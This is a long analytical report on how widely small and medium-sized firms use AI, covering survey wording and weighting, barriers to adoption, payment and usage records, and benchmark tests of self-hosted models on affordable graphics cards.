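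Ruling out sector mix as the explanation for the gap requires microdata, meaning the answers of individual firms rather than published averages. Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026), in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, used microdata from 15 OECD countries on AI and four other technologies, including robotics and 3D printing. They found that larger firms use these technologies more and that the mix of sectors does not explain the difference. In an earlier OECD study of 11 countries, described in a VoxEU column, experts in each country ran the same statistical program on their own national survey to keep the calculations consistent.

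Large firms also use AI more in the United States. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper on a special Census Bureau questionnaire, found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI in the winter of 2025–26. Among information firms of all sizes, about 40% did.

Sectors are broad, however. Allen notes that professional services includes lawyers, accountants, advertising agencies, engineers and computer consultants, so a large firm and a small one in the same sector may do very different work. Size may also reflect differences in skills and experience with digital technology. Calvino and colleagues identify education, computing skills and earlier digitalisation as enabling adoption, which is roughly what Cohen and Levinthal meant by absorptive capacity. A 20-person accountancy practice with two good programmers might behave more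 like a large firm than its headcount suggests.

### Why surveys disagree

Eurostat finds that a fifth of EU firms use AI. The European Central Bank (ECB) surveyed about 6,000 firms in 12 euro-area countries in June and December 2025, and about 70% reported some use, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress*. The difference is similar within Ireland, where the ECB's survey put use at somewhat under 65% of firms, among the lowest rates it found, and the CSO's rate for the same year was 20.2%.

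Reported adoption depends heavily on what counts as use. The ECB let firms describe how much they used AI, and only 7% called their use significant. Eurostat's rate lies between the 7% and the 70%. The Irish results, which come from the same European questionnaire as Eurostat's, record particular technologies, such as AI for data mining (10.8% of firms) and for generating language (9.3%). A manager whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot for help might well tell the ECB that the firm makes a little use of AI but select none of the technologies on such a list. Broad questions can also count software that isn't AI. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports a European Commission poll in which 42% of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms used AI or "algorithmic management", which includes scheduling software with no AI in it.

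A change in the Census Bureau's survey question offers a rough test of how wording affects measured adoption. Until autumn 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and since November it has asked about "any of its business functions". The rate rose from 10% in September to 17.3% in November, according to EIG, an American research group. Allen found that it rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A furniture maker that used AI only for its advertising could truthfully have answered no to the old question, while the two questions are nearly the same for an advertising agency.

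In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again. Willison found that it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new name does not seem to have confused many people. The national rate was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

Adoption rates also depend on how firms are weighted. Official surveys mostly count each firm once, but some researchers weight firms by number of staff. If 20 of 99 firms with 10 staff each use AI, and so does one firm with 990 staff, then 21% of the firms use AI, but 60% of employees work for a firm that does. The 21% is more useful to a small-business owner who wants to know what similar firms do.

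Allen compares three American surveys from late 2025 that produced very different estimates of AI adoption. The Census Bureau estimated that 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior executives, weighted by employment, estimated that 78% of the workforce was employed at firms using AI. Allen thinks the main reason the figures differ is probably that the surveys use different samples and count different things.

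*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census Bureau's answers by employment, which raises the adoption rate from 18% to 32%. Weighting thus accounts for only roughly 14 of the 60 points between the Census Bureau and Atlanta Fed rates. Wording and the choice of respondent seem to matter more than Allen's account implies.

Executives may see more AI use than the people who fill in government forms. About 10% to 11% of Census respondents say they do not know whether their firm uses AI, but even if all their firms did, the Bureau's rate would reach only 29%. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, though for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Those who do can truthfully say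 that their firms use AI. Allen adds that senior leaders may now face pressure to report AI use as an efficiency measure.

These differences affect the gap between large and small firms as well as the overall rate. If a firm counts as a user whenever anyone in it uses AI, large firms are more likely to count because they employ more people. Suppose one employee in 50 uses AI at work, in firms of every size. A firm with 10 staff then has an 18% chance of containing at least one user, and a firm with 250 staff has a 99% chance. A survey that caught every user would find a gap of 81 points, although employees of small firms used AI as much as anyone else. In practice, the person answering for a large firm will not know about every user, which reduces the measured gap.

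The gap between small and large firms can disappear when surveys ask about heavy use of AI instead of any use. Among UK firms that use AI, the ONS found that 17% of those with fewer than 10 staff use it extensively, compared with 9% of those with 250 or more. Multiplied by the adoption rates, these shares come to about 4.8% of all micro firms and 4.4% of all large ones, so the UK's 21-point gap in adoption does not carry over to heavy use. The ONS treats these answers as early indications, and a firm with three staff can more easily describe its use as extensive than one with 3,000.

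Asking only about language models has a similar effect. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, Allen found comparable rates of language-model use in every size class below 250 staff, and higher use only among the largest firms. This is roughly what one would expect if fixed costs hold small firms back, because a chatbot subscription needs little setting up.

### Surveys by software vendors

The highest adoption figures for small firms usually come from companies that sell to them. Two of the best-known surveys are by Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, and Thryv, which sells marketing software. According to Capsule, which also sells to small firms, Salesforce surveys leaders of small and medium-sized businesses around the world, with more weight on growing companies, and Thryv surveys its own audience. A business that already follows a software company is more likely to use AI than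 a typical roofer or café, and surveying more businesses of the same kind does not correct for this.

Surveys by organisations with nothing to sell can also overstate adoption. When the OECD recruited 2,018 small and medium-sized firms through online platforms, 61% used AI, as Inc. Arabia reported, compared with 17% of small and 30% of medium-sized firms in the OECD's official database. The OECD said that its sample was more digitally mature than most firms. Vendors have less reason to disclose such a bias, since an owner who believes that most rivals already use AI is easier to sell to. Vendors' surveys may be a fair guide to what their customers do with AI, but they are weak evidence of how many small firms use it.

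## Surveys of reasons: what holds small firms back and what pushes them

The British government has commissioned two telephone surveys on why firms don't use AI. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 private firms with at least five employees between February and May 2025. Interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology at each firm, so the answers miss staff who use AI without telling anyone. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, repeated the survey with 3,503 firms between January and April 2026.

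AI use doubled between the two surveys. Dwelly, a lettings company, split the firms without AI into those that thought it irrelevant to them and those that simply had no plans. Ingham (2026), in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, reports the results:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI | 16% | 32% |
| Plans to use it | 5% | 6% |
| Has no current plans | 29% | 24% |
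| Considers AI not relevant | 51% | 38% |

The share of firms with neither AI nor plans for it fell by 18 points, from 80% to 62%, and a drop in the group that called AI "not relevant" accounts for 13 of those points. A haulier's or a builder's work changes little in a year, so many owners who called AI irrelevant in 2025 probably didn't know what it could do, or tried it again once the tools had improved. Others may have been right, since much of the work in construction, transport and hospitality is manual or face to face. About nine in ten firms in those sectors neither used AI nor planned to in 2025.

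### No use for AI, or no means of using it

Firms in the 2025 survey most often said that they had not identified a need for AI. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* puts the share at 71%. Another common answer was a lack of AI skills or knowledge, at 60%, according to DSIT data quoted in *The AI skills gap uncovered* by Nasstar, an IT services company. At least 31% of firms gave both answers, since the two shares add up to 131%. Only 51% considered AI irrelevant, so at least a fifth of firms must have thought that it might be relevant without knowing what they would do with it.

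DSIT also asked firms how significant each barrier was, which produces a very different ranking. Ethical concerns came top at 80%, followed by high costs at 76% and unclear regulation at 72%. Only firms that faced a barrier rated it, so these percentages are not shares of all businesses. If, hypothetically, one firm in ten had ethical concerns and 80% of those called them significant, ethics would be a significant barrier for 8% of firms.

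The adoption threshold shows why firms that see no use for AI need different help from firms that lack the means to adopt it. The six-person accountancy practice would save $2,460 a year per user after paying for subscriptions, or $14,760 in total, which is $5,240 too little to recover a one-off cost of $20,000 within a year. A grant of $6,000 would change its decision. But if the owner believed AI would save no time, the government could pay the whole $20,000 and the owner would still expect to lose $1,800 a year on subscriptions. Until this owner sees AI working in a similar practice, a grant will either go unclaimed or pay for software that nobody uses.

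Owners differ sharply in what they expect from AI. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) analysed answers from 672 British firms, mostly members of the British Chambers of Commerce (BCC) with 250 or fewer staff, in January and February 2026. Among firms already using AI, 71.9% expected it to raise their productivity, compared with 2.3% of those with no plans to use it. Owners who have decided against AI may understate its benefits to justify the decision, but a lower price is unlikely to interest many of those who don't expect AI to raise their productivity.

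A shortage of skills is harder to classify, since a firm that doesn't understand AI can't easily judge whether it has a use for it. The 2026 survey treated the two problems as one barrier, described as limited skills, expertise or understanding of use cases. Cohen and Levinthal's concept of absorptive capacity also covers both. Training might therefore help some firms find a use for AI, whereas money alone would not.

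*Empowering SMEs in the age of AI*, an OECD report based on a survey of 2,018 SMEs, found that 64% wanted direct financial aid for digitalisation, while 24% wanted cheaper and more flexible training. This is weak evidence that aid would change what firms do, since few owners would turn down cash. Lack of awareness is a more basic obstacle. Among firms that had received no government support, 65% did not know that any existed, and another 21% knew but saw no need to apply.

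A new British scheme, the SME Technology Adoption Accelerator, offers small firms both discounted software and training from technology and finance companies, according to Business Quarter's *British businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). The British Chambers of Commerce wants grants, a national skills framework and a central hub for practical advice. The discounts will matter least to the largest group of non-users, who don't see anything worth buying.

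### Why cost ranks higher in some surveys

The OECD survey gives a different impression of what holds small firms back. The most common difficulties were maintenance costs (39%), lack of time for training (38%) and hardware costs (37%), while 13% mentioned difficulty understanding and following digital laws. These figures cover digital tools in general, so a firm struggling to pay for an online shop counts the same as one struggling to pay for AI.

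The wording of the OECD survey also favours complaints about resources. The OECD asked businesses which barriers they encountered "when using digital tools" and let them pick up to three from a list. The list included 16 difficulties, such as untrained staff and incompatible software, and the closest option to "we have no use for this" was that digitalisation was a low priority. DSIT's respondents could say that they had no need for AI, and most did. The results are compatible because the OECD asked firms what gets in the way of using technology, while DSIT asked what prevents them from adopting AI at all.

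*Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs*, a survey of 1,320 firms carried out with Strand Partners, lists cost, skills and a need for proof that the technology works as barriers. The need for proof is about whether AI would be useful to the firm, though it can be mistaken for caution. In DSIT's follow-up interviews, small firms that planned to adopt talked about quick, cheap trials, while a hotel manager had to show the owner a return on investment before spending £50,000. Of the 104 firms in the 2025 survey that planned to adopt within a year, 47% had set no specific budget and another 25% didn't know what their budget was. Firms that haven't priced AI are partly guessing when they answer questions about cost.

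### What firms notice after they start

Users and non-users give different reasons. Ingham reports that in the 2026 survey, 65% of firms without AI cited the lack of a clear business case or a proven return. Limited skills or understanding was a problem for 78% of firms planning to adopt AI and 67% of those that already had.

A firm with no plans for AI has little reason to check whether its staff could run it. Once it starts planning, it discovers what it doesn't know. In the 2025 survey, 54% of firms using AI felt ready to do more with it, but only 34% of those planning to use it felt ready to begin. The users may have learned by doing or been better prepared from the start.

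Users complained more about a lack of skills in 2026 than in 2025, when 54% said it was holding back wider use. The question was worded more narrowly in 2025, which could explain some of the rise. Twice as many firms were also using AI in 2026, and the newer users probably knew less about it than the earlier enthusiasts. The figures do not mean that the average user has become less skilled.

Bharier and his co-authors could follow a small number of firms from one year to the next. Of the firms that intended to adopt AI in 2024, 38% were using it in 2025. We would learn more about the role of money, time and skills from the other 62% than from firms that never wanted AI, but surveys usually report the first group's reasons only as one column among several. Of the firms already using AI in 2024, 96% were still using it a year later.

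DSIT's interviewees named data security and the accuracy of AI's output as the main challenges in using it safely, but most said that their doubts had neither prevented nor delayed their use of it. Non-users expressed more distrust, often because they could not picture how AI would work in their business. In the OECD survey, however, users worried more than non-users about digital security. They may have had more to lose, since an accountancy practice that has never put a client's file into a chatbot does not risk exposing the file that way.

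Asking users about barriers has the opposite drawback. Their answers will leave out the barriers that stop firms from adopting AI, because those firms are not users. If cost kept out every firm that couldn't afford AI, few users would mention cost. Surveys of users can show what limits the depth of use, but evidence on what limits adoption has to come from non-users, who are often guessing.

### Novices, optimisers, explorers and champions

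The G7 blueprint divides adopters into four types by how far they have got with AI. The OECD's survey uses the same types but calls the most advanced "champions" instead of "transformers". Customised tools here include AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task, such as handling a booking and its invoice, without a person prompting each step.

| | Narrow use | Use across the business |
|---|---|---|
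| **Standard tools** | Novices: 76% | Optimisers: 15.3% |
| **Customised tools or agents** | Explorers: 5% | Champions: 3.6% |

The shares refer to the 1,240 firms that used AI. Only 56.6% of these firms confined AI to isolated tasks, so at least a quarter of the "novices" must have gone further, probably by using AI throughout one function such as marketing. An accountancy practice whose 20 staff all draft every client letter with a chatbot could still count as a novice.

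Companies such as Amazon, the Japanese online marketplace Rakuten and the accounting-software company Sage sent the OECD's questionnaire to small firms on their platforms, so every respondent already sold, delivered or kept its books online. Retailers made up 42% of the sample, compared with 22% of SMEs in the countries surveyed. The makeup of the sample helps explain the high adoption rate of 61% and why marketing content was the most common use of standard AI tools.

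Firms in Japan gave 1,376 of the 2,018 answers, and firms in Finland and the United States gave 23 each. The OECD usually averages the country results so that Japan doesn't dominate, which gives one Finnish firm as much influence as about 60 Japanese ones. For the four types, however, it counts every firm equally, and about three-quarters of the users are Japanese. The 76% figure therefore mainly describes Japanese firms that sell online. The share of novices among all small firms that use AI may well be higher.

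### Competitive pressure

Firms rarely cite competition when a questionnaire asks why they adopted AI. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 65% of firms using or planning to use AI gave efficiency or productivity as a reason, 16% wanted to help their employees and 12% wanted to cut costs. But in longer interviews with some of these firms, many users said their main reason was to stay competitive.

The same firm can truthfully give either efficiency or competition as its reason for adopting AI. For example, an accounting practice may buy an assistant to work faster because a rival has started returning accounts in two days. Efficiency is a poor explanation for why some firms adopted AI and others did not, because nearly every business wants it, including the 80% that had neither AI nor plans for it.

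Some firms felt pressure from their rivals' use of AI but overestimated how common it was. The users DSIT interviewed tended to think that most businesses had AI. "Everyone seems to be using it and everyone is talking about it," said one from a very small transport firm. At the time, 90% of transport and storage firms neither used AI nor planned to. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite error among euro-area firms, which on average underestimated their rivals' use of AI. Both findings can be true if users overestimate adoption and the far more numerous non-users underestimate it.

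DSIT also asked interviewees who had no plans for AI whether its adoption in their industry was inevitable, and most thought it was. All 100 interviewees, including those who used AI, were volunteers, so the interviews give no reliable percentage for British firms. They do show that an owner can expect AI to arrive and still choose not to adopt it in the early years. One small construction firm preferred to wait until it was an established technology. This is another example of the value of waiting, and it makes a belief that adoption is inevitable a weak predictor of what a firm will do next year.

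The OECD asked all its respondents whether they risked falling behind competitors if they did not use AI more, and half agreed. In the OECD's chart, 44% of non-users and 74% of users agreed, although its text gives 77% for users. Based on the chart's figures, the odds of agreeing were 3.6 times as high for users as for non-users.

These numbers are rougher than they look. If 61% of the firms used AI and the two groups agreed at the rates in the chart, 62% of all firms should have agreed, but the OECD reports 50%. Averaging across countries with two dozen respondents each can cause this kind of discrepancy, and only 1,555 firms answered the question.

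The odds ratio also cannot show whether worry or AI use came first. It is the same whether it compares users' odds of worrying with non-users' or worried firms' odds of using AI with other firms'. Pressure may have pushed firms to adopt AI, or, as the OECD acknowledges, firms that use AI may see what it can do and start to worry about rivals who use it better.

The OECD also estimated how several characteristics together predicted AI use among 1,195 firms in Japan. Firms that felt at risk from competitors were more likely to use AI in every version of the calculation, even after allowing for size, sector and the age of the firm and its chief executive. The OECD describes the link as strong but gives no figure for it. The separate contribution of competitive pressure is hard to interpret because the characteristics included digital maturity, and the OECD's maturity scale counts AI use towards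 its top levels, so the calculation was partly circular.

Academic studies built on the technology–organisation–environment framework usually measure competitive pressure by asking a manager to rate statements such as "our competitors benefit from AI" from one to seven. In the same questionnaire, the manager reports what the firm has adopted. A manager who is excited about AI will tend to give high answers to both, so the answers will correlate even if competitors had no influence. Researchers call this common-method bias. Statistical techniques can test for some forms of it, but it is safer to put the two sets of questions to different people or ask them at different times.

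A firm's outlook can also produce the link between watching rivals and using AI. In Bharier and colleagues' data, firms that expected to grow had roughly twice the odds of using AI, after allowing for size, sector, region, revenue per worker and profit margin. An ambitious owner probably adopts new tools early and watches rivals closely, without either habit causing the other.

The randomised experiment by Baumann and colleagues avoids these problems, so it is better evidence that pressure matters than any correlation from a questionnaire. However, it measured only plans, which small firms often abandon within the year.

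### What firms expect for their work and staff

Few small firms say that AI has changed how many people they employ. More than 90% of AI users in the survey analysed by Bharier and his colleagues reported no effect on staffing in the past 12 months. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) puts the figure for SMEs alone at 95%, and 86% said job roles had not changed.

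The share of users that had cut staff because of AI differed by the kind of AI they had. Of the 363 users, 298 had only general tools such as ChatGPT, and about 3% of these (roughly nine firms) had cut staff. The other 65 had systems made for their own operations, and about a fifth of these (roughly 13 firms) had cut staff. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but Bharier and colleagues point out that a firm already planning to cut jobs might commission a system for that purpose. In that case, the job losses would have happened anyway.

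77% of users expected AI to have no effect on staffing over the next 12 months, while the rest expected cuts, expected growth or did not know. Firms that planned to train staff in AI were more likely to expect cuts (14%) than firms that did not (4%). Some owners may be training three people to do the work of four, so spending on training does not guarantee that a firm means to keep everyone.

In about 3.5% of AI-using firms, AI did at least half the work. These firms tended to be small and to expect to add staff, and none had cut jobs in the previous year. There were only about a dozen of them, so this is only weak evidence that some young businesses start with AI instead of replacing people with it.

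Executives in larger samples predict small changes. Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years, or about a seventh of one job at a 20-person accountancy practice. Employees expected a 0.5% rise. Most of the British firms that DSIT interviewed in 2025 expected to have about the same number of staff in 2030, with smaller back-office teams at most.

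Firms report saving time far more often than saving money. In the BCC's latest survey, reported in December 2026 and covering more than 1,300 businesses, 67% of AI users said it saved their employees time, and 45% had introduced substantial new activities that it made possible. In the government's 2026 survey, half of the users reported higher productivity and described the gain as modest. Costs had fallen for 24% and risen for 9%, while 64% saw no immediate financial effect. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

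Reported benefits depend on how the question is asked. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 75% of users picked improved workforce productivity as an effect of AI, but only 56% of the same users reported an increase when asked how employees' overall productivity had changed since adoption. Among Japanese users in the OECD survey, 2% of those who used AI for isolated tasks called its effect transformational, compared with 23% of those who used it throughout the business. Wider use may bring larger gains, but the gap may also arise because firms whose first trial fails are unlikely to extend AI to every department.

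## Records of use and spending: how much small firms use the AI they have

In July 2026 the American bank JPMorgan Chase surveyed about 700 small-business owners, and 83% said they used AI, counting AI features inside other software. Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026) reports that only about 16% of the bank's small-business customers paid for an AI tool with its business credit card that month. Some of the owners bank elsewhere, so the two groups differ, but the figures suggest that perhaps one in five small firms using AI leaves a payment on record. So payment records and providers' logs miss a lot of use, but what they record did happen, and they can show how much a firm uses AI as well as whether it does.

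### How many small firms pay

Two other companies publish similar records. Capital on Tap, which issues credit cards to small British firms, counts payments to specialist AI providers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays its customers' bills, also counts AI items on invoices and splits its customers by size. The Ramp figures here are for firms with 1 to 24 staff and come from its *Business Spending Report Summer 2026* (2026).

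| Record | Period | Share of small firms paying for AI | What a typical payer spends in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase (US) | July 2026 | About 16% | No more than $50 per firm |
| Capital on Tap (UK) | April to June 2026 | 12.8% | About £25 per firm |
| Ramp (US) | July 2026 | 49.5% | $22.79 per employee |

Ramp presents its figures as the share of American businesses that pay for AI, and argues that surveys like the Census Bureau's understate adoption. But the 16% in Chase's records is a little below the 21% to 24% that the Census Bureau finds among the smallest employers, as one would expect if some of those firms use free tools. A simpler explanation for Ramp's 49.5% is that its customers are unusual. AI accounts for 5.8% of their non-payroll spending, according to Ramp's monthly index (2026), compared with 0.15% of card spending among Capital on Tap's customers. The two percentages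 are shares of different totals, but that hardly explains a fortyfold difference.

The typical British firm that buys AI spent about £48 a quarter on it from spring 2023 to early 2025. Spending then rose by half in a year, to £75.60 in the second quarter of 2026. A typical single payment is £18.10, so this is about four payments a quarter, or slightly more than one monthly subscription. One subscription covers the whole firm if the owner works alone, but in a 20-person accountancy practice it would mean that one person has the paid version.

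Payment records offer some support for the idea that young firms raise the adoption rate among the smallest businesses. JPMorganChase Institute's *Small Business in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that firms founded in 2025 reached a 10% adoption rate within six months, while those founded in 2019 took more than six years. But six years after 2019 is 2025, so both groups reached 10% at roughly the same time, and the contrast mostly reflects when cheap assistants became available. The difference by age is modest in Chase's July figures, in which 17% of businesses aged five to ten years paid for AI, compared with 13% of those at least 20 years old.

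### Spending per employee

Small firms that pay for AI spend much more per employee than large ones. In July, the median in Ramp's data was $22.79 per employee for firms with 1 to 24 staff, $9.28 for those with 25 to 99 and $3.39 for those with 100 or more. At those rates, the 20-person practice would spend $456 a month and a company with 500 staff would spend $1,695. If they spent it all on subscriptions at $25 a month, the practice could cover 18 of its 20 people and the company about 68 of its 500.

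Part of this nearly sevenfold difference arises because a firm can't buy a fraction of a subscription. At that price, a two-person firm that pays for AI spends at least $12.50 a head, while a company with 500 staff and a single subscription spends five cents a head and still counts as a payer. Firms with a handful of staff probably raise the median for the smallest class a lot, and a practice with 20 is likely to spend well below that per head.

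Start-ups also raise the small-firm figure. Firms with venture capital spend a median of $76.29 per employee a month, compared with $8.00 for firms with neither venture capital nor private-equity owners. At $8.00 per employee, the practice would spend $160 a month, or about six subscriptions.

Ramp's medians by size must cover only firms that pay for AI, since fewer than half of small firms paid anything in July and the median for all of them would be zero. Among large firms, 66.5% paid, so the median large firm spent something. Small firms therefore look like heavier users than large ones when the comparison covers only paying firms, but lighter users when it uses the median across all firms.

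Average spending is a poor benchmark for either group. When the Atlanta Fed (2026) asked firms what they expected to spend on AI in 2026, the raw average was $3,108 per employee, but more than half expected to spend $200 or less. An annual $200 is under $17 a month, close to the $15.70 that Ramp's median payer spent in September. The top 1% of Ramp's payers spent $9,568 per employee that month.

### ChatGPT in listed companies

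Logs of what staff do with AI measure depth of use better than spending does, because a firm pays for a subscription whether or not anyone uses it. The largest study of such logs to separate firms by size is *How Organizations Use AI* (August 2026). OpenAI employs three of its five authors and paid the other two as contractors. The study uses records from customers that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that an organisation buys and administers centrally, between January 2024 and March 2026. The records show how many people used it each week, how many messages they sent and how many tokens the models wrote in reply.

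The researchers matched customer accounts to companies on the American stock market, partly by hand and partly with a language model, and took the companies' size and finances from Compustat, a financial database. They kept only a random sample of the matched customers, to avoid revealing too much about OpenAI's business. That left 417 companies with ChatGPT Enterprise to compare with 11,784 without it.

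The early adopters were much bigger. Their median headcount in 2024 was 2,934, compared with 424 for the others, and their median revenue was about eleven times as high. Companies in the top quarter of their industry by revenue were 7.2 percentage points more likely to adopt in a given year than the rest, and those in the top 5% were 11.3 points more likely. The true gaps are probably larger, because many adopters were left out, which makes adoption look rarer than it is.

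Among adopters, use per employee falls as companies grow, mainly because a smaller share of staff use ChatGPT. The estimates imply that if 30% of staff at one company used it each week, about 21% would do so at an otherwise similar company ten times the size. Messages per active user hardly vary with headcount.

*How Organizations Use AI* agrees with the payment data that smaller adopters use AI more per head. Neither source is ideal for SMEs, since Ramp's gap is partly arithmetic and even the smaller companies in OpenAI's sample mostly have hundreds of staff. In the ONS's survey of British firms, micro firms also reported extensive use more often than large ones. Small firms that pay for AI therefore seem to use it at least as much per head as large firms do, and probably more. The evidence doesn't show that each user in a small firm does more with it.

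*How Organizations Use AI* concludes that the spread of AI may at first reinforce the differences between firms, because the companies that adopt it early are also the best equipped to fit it into their work. The evidence that early adopters are better equipped is mixed. Adopters had spent more per employee on sales, management and administration by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which fits the theory that AI needs complementary investment. Outside technology and research-heavy industries, though, the link between this spending and adoption was half as strong and could be due to chance.

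The heaviest users also had higher revenue and market value per employee than light users or non-users. That may well be a selection effect, since the study did not test whether ChatGPT raised either. Lower use per head at the biggest companies would also slow any widening of the gap between them and smaller listed companies. The researchers caution that their results don't establish how adoption varies among small private firms, so the conclusion applies only to listed companies and not to, say, a 20-person practice.

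Customers' use, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of that growth came from companies that already had ChatGPT Enterprise at the start. Use accelerated at the same time, in early 2026, for companies that had adopted at different dates. The researchers attribute this to developments that affected all customers, which could include better models. If they are right, a firm that starts late misses less than it would if use grew mainly with experience.

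### From 1.4 to 1.6 tools

Hale (2026), in *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI*, reported that the number of AI tools businesses use had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 in three years. The figures come from ONS survey answers and, like the ONS's headline adoption rate, include the largest firms and leave out micro firms. The ONS also counts kinds of technology, such as language models or image processing, rather than products, so a firm that buys both ChatGPT and Claude is counted as using one technology.

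The average covers only firms that use AI, and that group grew from about 12% of firms to about 35%. If the newcomers use 1.4 technologies each, as the early adopters did in 2023, the early adopters must have reached about 2.0 for the overall average to be 1.6. The average can therefore stay fairly flat even when some firms use a good deal more AI. If non-users count as zero, the average across all firms more than tripled, from 0.17 technologies to 0.56.

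Capital on Tap's records fit the headline more closely. Among small firms that buy AI, the share paying two or more providers rose from 11.6% in early 2023 to 28.2% in the second quarter of 2026, mostly in the past year. Adding up each provider's share of buyers gives an average of about 1.4 providers per buyer.

The ONS has reason to call British AI adoption shallow. Among firms with 10 or more staff that use AI, only 10% told the ONS that they use it extensively, and 15% said more than half of their employees use it in their daily work.

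### What the records miss

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own server sends no messages to a provider, and its bank sees only the purchase of a computer. Renting a graphics processor is easier to detect, because Ramp counts such rentals as AI spending. Ramp also reports that 0.3% of its customers pay DeepSeek and 0.2% pay Mistral, both developers of open-weight models. These figures are a poor measure of how common self-hosting is, because a firm that downloads a DeepSeek model pays DeepSeek nothing.

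Staff who use their own accounts are just as hard to see in company records. University of Warwick's *UK’s AI subscription surge* describes a study of anonymised bank and card records, in which 16% of people in office-based roles paid for a personal AI subscription. At that rate, about three people in the 20-person practice would have one. Some will use it for work, yet the practice could appear in every company record as a non-user. Company records can also overstate business use if an owner puts a subscription for private use on the business card. Free tools leave no payment record, and they are among the most common ways of getting AI in British manufacturing, retail and hospitality, according to the ONS.

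Each provider has usage records only for its own customers. In Ramp's September data, 55.9% of firms paid for some AI, 43.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. OpenAI's logs would therefore miss more than a quarter of the paying firms. At least half of the paying firms must buy from both companies, so OpenAI's logs would show only part of their AI use. *How Organizations Use AI* counts a company that relies on Claude as a non-adopter.

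Card records cover spending across providers, but they also have gaps. Capital on Tap counts only specialist AI companies, and the providers it names do not include Microsoft or Google, whose assistants many small firms get with their email and office software. *Anthropic subscriptions overtake OpenAI in the UK, fresh data suggests* (Hunt, 2026) describes the company's data as covering all UK business spending on AI firms, but the data covers only one card issuer's customers.

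Spending is also only a rough measure of use. In Capital on Tap's data, Anthropic took 54% of AI spending and OpenAI 27%, although more of the firms paid OpenAI (65%) than Anthropic (49%). The average Anthropic customer therefore spent about 2.6 times as much with Anthropic as the average OpenAI customer spent with OpenAI, which may reflect heavier use, more expensive plans or both. Among customers whose token use Ramp tracks, token volume rose 37% in the four weeks to late October while spending rose 9%, because prices fell.

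The newest figures are the least reliable, because payments arrive late. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that monthly spending by its top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 per employee. Ramp has since revised the August figure to $8,568, which is above the July figure used in the original comparison.

The missing data most likely to distort the comparison between small and large firms are payments that big companies make outside Ramp. Ramp divides the payments it records by a firm's whole headcount. A three-person studio may well put everything on one Ramp card, but a company with 2,000 staff may buy its main AI contract through another bank or as part of a larger software deal. The larger company would then appear to spend less per head than it does, and missing data would explain some of the sevenfold difference in spending per head.

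## Performance tests: what a self-hosted model on affordable hardware can do

Payment records show little about self-hosting, so most evidence about it comes from tests. A tester loads an open-weight model onto a graphics card, sends it artificial requests, and records how quickly the answers come back and how many are right. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (Khalil, Heilles and colleagues, 2025) and *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) report such tests with small firms in mind. Both used Nvidia gaming cards with list prices of $2,000 or less, but their estimates of how many people one card can serve differ.

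### How one server answers several people

A server first reads the whole prompt and then writes the answer token by token. Time to first token is the delay before the answer begins. Throughput is the number of tokens the server writes per second, either for one user or for all users together. For one user,

*time to full answer = time to first token + answer length ÷ that user's tokens per second*

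To generate each token, a graphics card has to read from its memory every parameter the model uses. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, can read up to 1.8 terabytes a second. A 17-gigabyte model that uses all its parameters for each token can therefore generate at most about 106 tokens a second for one user (1,800 ÷ 17). Mixture-of-experts models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so they can run much faster than other models of the same size.

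Ten people can share a graphics card and each get more than a tenth of the speed one person would get alone, because the software can fetch the model's parameters once and use them to write the next token of all ten answers. This is called batching. But the server has to store intermediate results for every token of every open request, and these take up memory next to the model. When the memory is full, new requests have to queue.

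Knoop and Holtmann tested the RTX 5060 Ti, a $500 card with 16 gigabytes of memory, by sending prompts of about 2,000 tokens to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. With 16 requests at once, answers began after 0.4 seconds. With 32 they began after 9.9 seconds, and with 64 after 37 seconds. In both of the larger tests, total throughput was about 410 tokens a second, and each answer, once started, arrived at 19.5 tokens a second. Dividing 410 by 19.5 shows that the card was writing about 21 answers at a time while the other requests waited.

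### Two tests, two conclusions

Khalil and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B on an otherwise cheap computer with an RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

| | One user | Four users |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 0.17 s | 0.75 s |
| Tokens per second for each user | 192 | 47 |
| Time to full answer | 9.9 s | 57.8 s |

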